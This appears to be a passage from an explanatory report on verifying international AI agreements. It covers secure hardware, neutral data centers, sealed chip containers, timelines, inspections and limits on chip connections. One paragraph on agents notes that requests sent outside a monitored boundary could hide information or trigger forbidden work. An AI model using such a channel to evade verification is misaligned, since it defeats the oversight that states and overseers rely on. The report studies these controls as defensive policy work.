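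A company that rents cloud computers mainly wants to keep the provider from reading its data. Under a treaty, the Prover owns the building, can take the chips apart, and may gain by forging the record. Nvidia did not design the feature on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers also keep finding flaws in secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which presents a prototype for running safety tests in enclaves, cites attacks published in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

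*AViD Workshop 2026* similarly concludes that signed statements from chips inside an adversary's data center are unlikely to be enough on their own against a state. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as sensors that record power use. These measurements give only a rough picture of what the chips are doing, so they also reveal fewer secrets.

For state secrets, Harack relies on commitments and the neutral data center. The center takes the most sensitive work out of the Prover's hands, but it also puts both sides' secrets in one building, which would make it a target for every intelligence service. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data center was thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Cutting the neutral center off from all outside networks would help, but the two sides would then struggle to monitor it remotely. Harack and colleagues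 call the feasibility of such a center a major crux for AI verification. Until someone builds one, Harack's case is much stronger for commercial AI than for military or intelligence work.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove much of the need to trust hardware. They let a Prover show mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Harack and colleagues considered them too slow to use at scale, but wrote that dramatic progress could overturn many of their conclusions. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have sped up these proofs over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for the most advanced models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

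### Agents and hidden hardware

AI agents that use outside tools pose a problem that better security would not solve. The scheme can account for computation inside a closed boundary, but an agent that browses the internet constantly exchanges data with computers outside it. A harmless-looking request could carry hidden information or trigger forbidden work on a computer elsewhere. Commitments would keep the record of what crossed the boundary from being changed later, but they would not show what the data meant or what happened on the other side. Harack and colleagues say that their scheme alone cannot verify such work and that the problems may be unresolvable. A rule for agents would therefore have to cover the outside services too, or confine the agents to tools inside the boundary.

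The paper proposes a way to verify military chips without revealing their locations, though it calls the idea highly speculative. Both sides would inspect and seal a small data center built into a shipping container, which the Prover could then take anywhere. Equipment inside would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened the container and that the chips were following the rules. The Prover would run the network that carried this evidence, so that it could disguise the source. If the signal stopped for longer than an agreed time, the Prover would have to bring the container back for inspection.

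The sensors that guard the container could also reveal where it is. A Verifier might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, note exactly when each container's sensors registered it, and work out the location after a few repetitions. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. Repairs are also a problem, since every broken chip would mean either a trip back to the inspectors or a loss of computing power.

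Harack and colleagues also suggest that states run finished models in hidden containers but train new ones only in large data centers at known locations. If the agreement collapsed, each side could attack the other's training sites, but much of the computing power that both militaries relied on would probably survive. Each side would therefore gain less by striking first.

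## How long would it take, and what would have to be built?

The 2025 report and Harack's 2026 article give several estimates, each for a different amount of work, but Harack has not named a date by which states could verify an AI agreement. The table gives the report's figures and shows when the work would end if states started in December 2026.

| What would be ready | Estimated effort | End date |
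|---|---|---|
| Verification hardware outside the AI chips, such as network equipment | As little as several months | During 2027 |
| Acceptable checks at a few key data centers | About one year, in a "crash program" | End of 2027 |
| More robust checks that cover more compute | One to three years | End of 2027 to end of 2029 |
| New verification features inside AI chips, in wide use | Several years | Around 2030 or later |
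| The improved verdicts on each family of agreements | Five years | End of 2031 |

The five-year figure is a common reference point for comparing agreements. Harack and colleagues expect rules for data centers to become verifiable sooner.

All these periods start when governments begin a serious effort. A five-year effort that began when the report was published in July 2025 would end in mid-2030. In April 2026, Harack still wrote that a complete system would need "a few years of research, engineering, and policymaking" and that serious efforts "need to begin now", so he evidently did not think they were under way.

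The estimate of several months covers only designing, building and installing equipment with one narrow job. It leaves out the neutral data center where the checks would run. Harack and colleagues say that securing any data center against a capable state will take years of intense work. They do not know how long a neutral one would take, or whether anyone can build one that is secure enough. Because the system can't work without that data center, one to three years is a better guide than several months. For military secrets, even three years looks optimistic.

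Diplomacy could also take longer than engineering. The START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, had a verification protocol of 500 pages. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, but in December 1989 they were still agreeing on how to carry out its verification rules.

### Why new chip features take longer

To add a verification feature to AI chips, a company has to design a new chip, manufacture it and wait until it makes up a large share of the chips in use. Harack and colleagues expect this to take at least a few years and think it might need the active help of leading chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei.

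To estimate how long the last step could take, suppose the new chip goes on sale after two years and every AI chip sold from then on has the feature. Suppose also that the world's AI computing power doubles every year and that old chips stay in use. After *n* years of sales, chips without the feature would still provide 1/2ⁿ of all AI computing power. Chips with the feature would provide 80% a little more than four years after the work began, but it would take more than eight and a half years to reach 99%. Network equipment avoids this wait because technicians can connect it to chips that are already running.

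New chip features are also harder to trust. A rival would want to watch the chip being designed and made, but the companies involved depend on trade secrets, and their governments would treat losing those secrets as a security risk. Checking the finished chips is no easier, because even if a state took apart a few dozen, no known method would prove that the rest are identical. In some schemes, a single altered chip would be enough to defeat the system, for example by giving an outsider access to the data of a whole group of chips.

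Equipment outside the chip can use older and simpler components. Engineers can reliably photograph the full circuit of a single-layer chip with large features, so each side could check such a chip after delivery. The two sides could also make the components together in an older factory, where there are fewer secrets to protect. But simple components may be too slow.

Features on the chip do have advantages. They sit where the computation happens, and they can enforce a rule as well as check it, for instance by keeping the chip at reduced power until it receives a license. A modern chip is also harder for a small group to tamper with than a simple one. The delay applies only to new features, not to the confidential computing in existing chips.

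A middle way may be to mount a secure processor beside each AI chip, an option Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips that chip communicates with, and its enclosure might destroy the AI chip if anyone tried to open it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That would avoid the long wait for new chips to spread, though each side would still have to trust the processor.

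### What researchers would have to solve

Harack and colleagues list seven directions for research. They fall into four groups, according to the obstacle each would remove.

| Obstacle | Research that might remove it |
|---|---|
| A rival may doubt the equipment that records the computation | Test confidential computing against the most capable attackers; build network hardware that issues commitments; find out how far states can check finished chips or make chips together |
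| Someone may tamper with a site or steal secrets from it | Collect methods for inspecting and monitoring data centers; plan a neutral data center in detail |
| Armies will not reveal where their chips are | Study sealed data centers in shipping containers |
| Automated tests concentrate on finished models | Develop tests for training data, code and records of use |

The hardest engineering is in the second row. Both sides would have to watch the neutral data center continuously without creating new ways to spy on it. Cameras, microphones, power meters and radio sensors could each reveal an attack on the hardware, but nobody has established which combination would satisfy two hostile governments.

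To address doubts about chips, Harack and colleagues ask whether a factory could prove that it had made a published design unchanged, without revealing its production methods. If that fails, they suggest that rivals design chips openly and manufacture them jointly, using older technology.

Secure hardware would achieve little without good tests to run on it. Harack and colleagues say that methods for testing AI models must develop "enormously" before states can rely on them for high-stakes agreements. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems. The time estimates are for building infrastructure, and neither group can say when the tests will be good enough.

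Some of this research requires rivals to work together, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes as promising. A state is more likely to trust a device that its own engineers helped to design, but either government could delay the whole project by withdrawing its engineers.

### What states and companies could do first

A government can do much of the preparation without a treaty or a partner. Harack and colleagues advise states to train officials in AI and its verification. They also advise states to write their own tests for models, data and records of use, and to keep part of these tests secret. States could also fund rewards for anyone who finds flaws in a proposed scheme, and write domestic AI rules that fit a common technical standard.

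Another piece of advice is to keep AI chips away from advanced weapons. A government that puts them together may later have to refuse inspectors or move the chips at great expense. Companies are choosing sites for data centers now, so this mistake could limit what states can verify long after the verification technology is ready.

Companies could help develop open standards and testing tools. Those that sell in several countries have a reason to do so, because a shared standard would let them satisfy different regulators with the same equipment.

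The report recommends modest first steps for cooperation between states. Governments could start tracking AI chips and the machines that make them, even if each keeps its records to itself for now. They could also explicitly permit researchers from rival countries to discuss verification, and share what they learn with trusted partners.

An agreement could take effect before its verification system is complete. At first, a state might commit to a record of its activities but reveal the contents only after a long delay, which the parties would gradually shorten. A limited number of sensitive sites could be exempt in the early years. Neutral inspectors might do the first checks, and the rival's own inspectors could take over later. Harack and colleagues suggest these steps because states fear sudden changes in their security, but the other side might not discover a lie in a state's first record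 until years later.

### Who would pay?

According to Harack and colleagues, some agreements will need "major investments" in verification infrastructure, but they do not estimate the cost or the staff required. That makes the timetable hard to judge, because a one-year program might need a few hundred engineers or many thousands.

Once the verification system was built, its checks could slow down AI computations, and inspectors might have to be present whenever technicians replaced a broken chip. The authors call for further study of how much these measures would reduce efficiency. States would also have to decide how much expense and lost efficiency they would accept for each increase in certainty.

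Without political will, AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable", according to the report. The forecast that a robust system could exist within a few years applies only if key states "get serious", which makes it hard to test. If no system exists in 2030, Harack could fairly reply that governments never made the effort.

Harack hopes commercial demand will drive the early work. He expects that AI users, AI companies and leading states could start the first verification services with existing technology. A single system might show that a company complies with its own standards, domestic law and international agreements, which would lower the company's costs. Customers could check which model they were using. Countries that import AI services could demand proof that the provider cannot keep their data.

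This is plausible for confidential computing, which chip makers already sell. But no ordinary customer needs a data center that the United States and China guard together, or a network device that engineers from both countries have inspected. Commercial customers could therefore pay for the beginning of Harack's program, but governments would have to pay for most of the parts that make it useful between rival countries.

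### Using inspectors until the technology is ready

Scher and Thiergart offer a faster way to begin. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and Scher also co-wrote Harack's report, which has 27 authors. They find that most verification methods need years of research, but argue that states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed.

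Counting chips does not show what they compute. To address this, Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The group can still be used to answer questions, because text takes up little data, but it cannot efficiently join a large training run, in which chips must keep exchanging large updates to the model.

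Some assumed figures show the difference. If a group produces 100,000 pieces of text a second at four bytes each, it needs to send only 0.4 megabytes a second. An update for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is two terabytes. Sending one such update over a connection that carries ten megabytes a second would take more than two days, and training normally involves many thousands of updates.

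Inspectors could check such a limit without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. Harack and colleagues cite the pair's work as showing that hardware arrangements could make forbidden training about a hundred times as expensive. The limit would restrict training much less if developers learned to train models with far less communication.

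Harack and colleagues also see a role for inspectors, but doubt that inspection can keep up as the industry grows. The world already has millions of AI chips, and inspectors could not often examine all of them in detail. They would do better to check each site thoroughly once, return when the owner changes something, and make random visits. Interviews and whistleblower protection could also start fairly quickly, though they are less reliable.

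The two works differ mainly in what governments would have to accept. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for preventing major risks, in which case governments might tolerate intrusive visits. Harack and colleagues want a system that suspicious armies and intelligence agencies could accept, so they have to wait for better technology. If a crisis made an agreement urgent, inspectors and connection limits would probably be the only tools available in time.

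Scher has since co-written a proposal that would need such tools (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances toward superintelligence until developers can proceed safely. The agreement would restrict the scale of AI training, and states would track AI chips to verify compliance.

### What had started by the end of 2026

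Engineers have begun to build parts of the system. Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Devices copy the rack's network traffic so that a Verifier can repeat some of the computations and compare the results. This is close to the network approach in Harack's report, but a large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, far more than one rack holds.

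Amodo also describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, a startup, on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Harack's report calls for this kind of hostile testing, and the outcome will be better evidence about the timetable than further designs would be.

But the engineers do not yet know what governments want them to prove. Amodo gives three possible claims: that certain chips run only finished models, that a company is using a model that has passed agreed tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Some tools would work for several claims and others for only one. Until governments choose, the engineers have to spread their work over several designs, and some of it may be wasted.

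In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and consider verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They judge that the methods "vary in maturity" and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will still require more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, sixteen months after Harack's report. Two of its twelve authors, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, worked with Harack on the paper about cooperation between rivals.

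Political interest has grown faster than the technology. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field, reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers jointly asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to a commentary from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the heads of American and Chinese AI laboratories are moving toward agreement that safety is important.

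Governments have been more cautious. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and official talks on AI were among the results. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* notes that China announced the talks as a formal outcome while the United States had issued no matching statement. The paper also predicts that disputes over access and verification will make the talks fragile.

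On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The independent checks could create demand for verification tools, but the compact is still a proposal. None of these steps is the intense, state-backed program that Harack's estimates assume.

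### Could verification arrive too late?

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028. By this he means roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Harack does not base his timetable on this forecast or compare the two. A crash program that began in December 2026 would cover a few key data centers by about the end of 2027, when the period in Legg's forecast ends. Broader checks could take until the end of 2029.

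If Legg is right, states would probably have no robust way to verify that developers follow rules on training the first such systems. They could still use a later verification system to check how developers train more powerful successors and how people use the models in data centers. Control over the first models would be harder to recover if copies had already spread.
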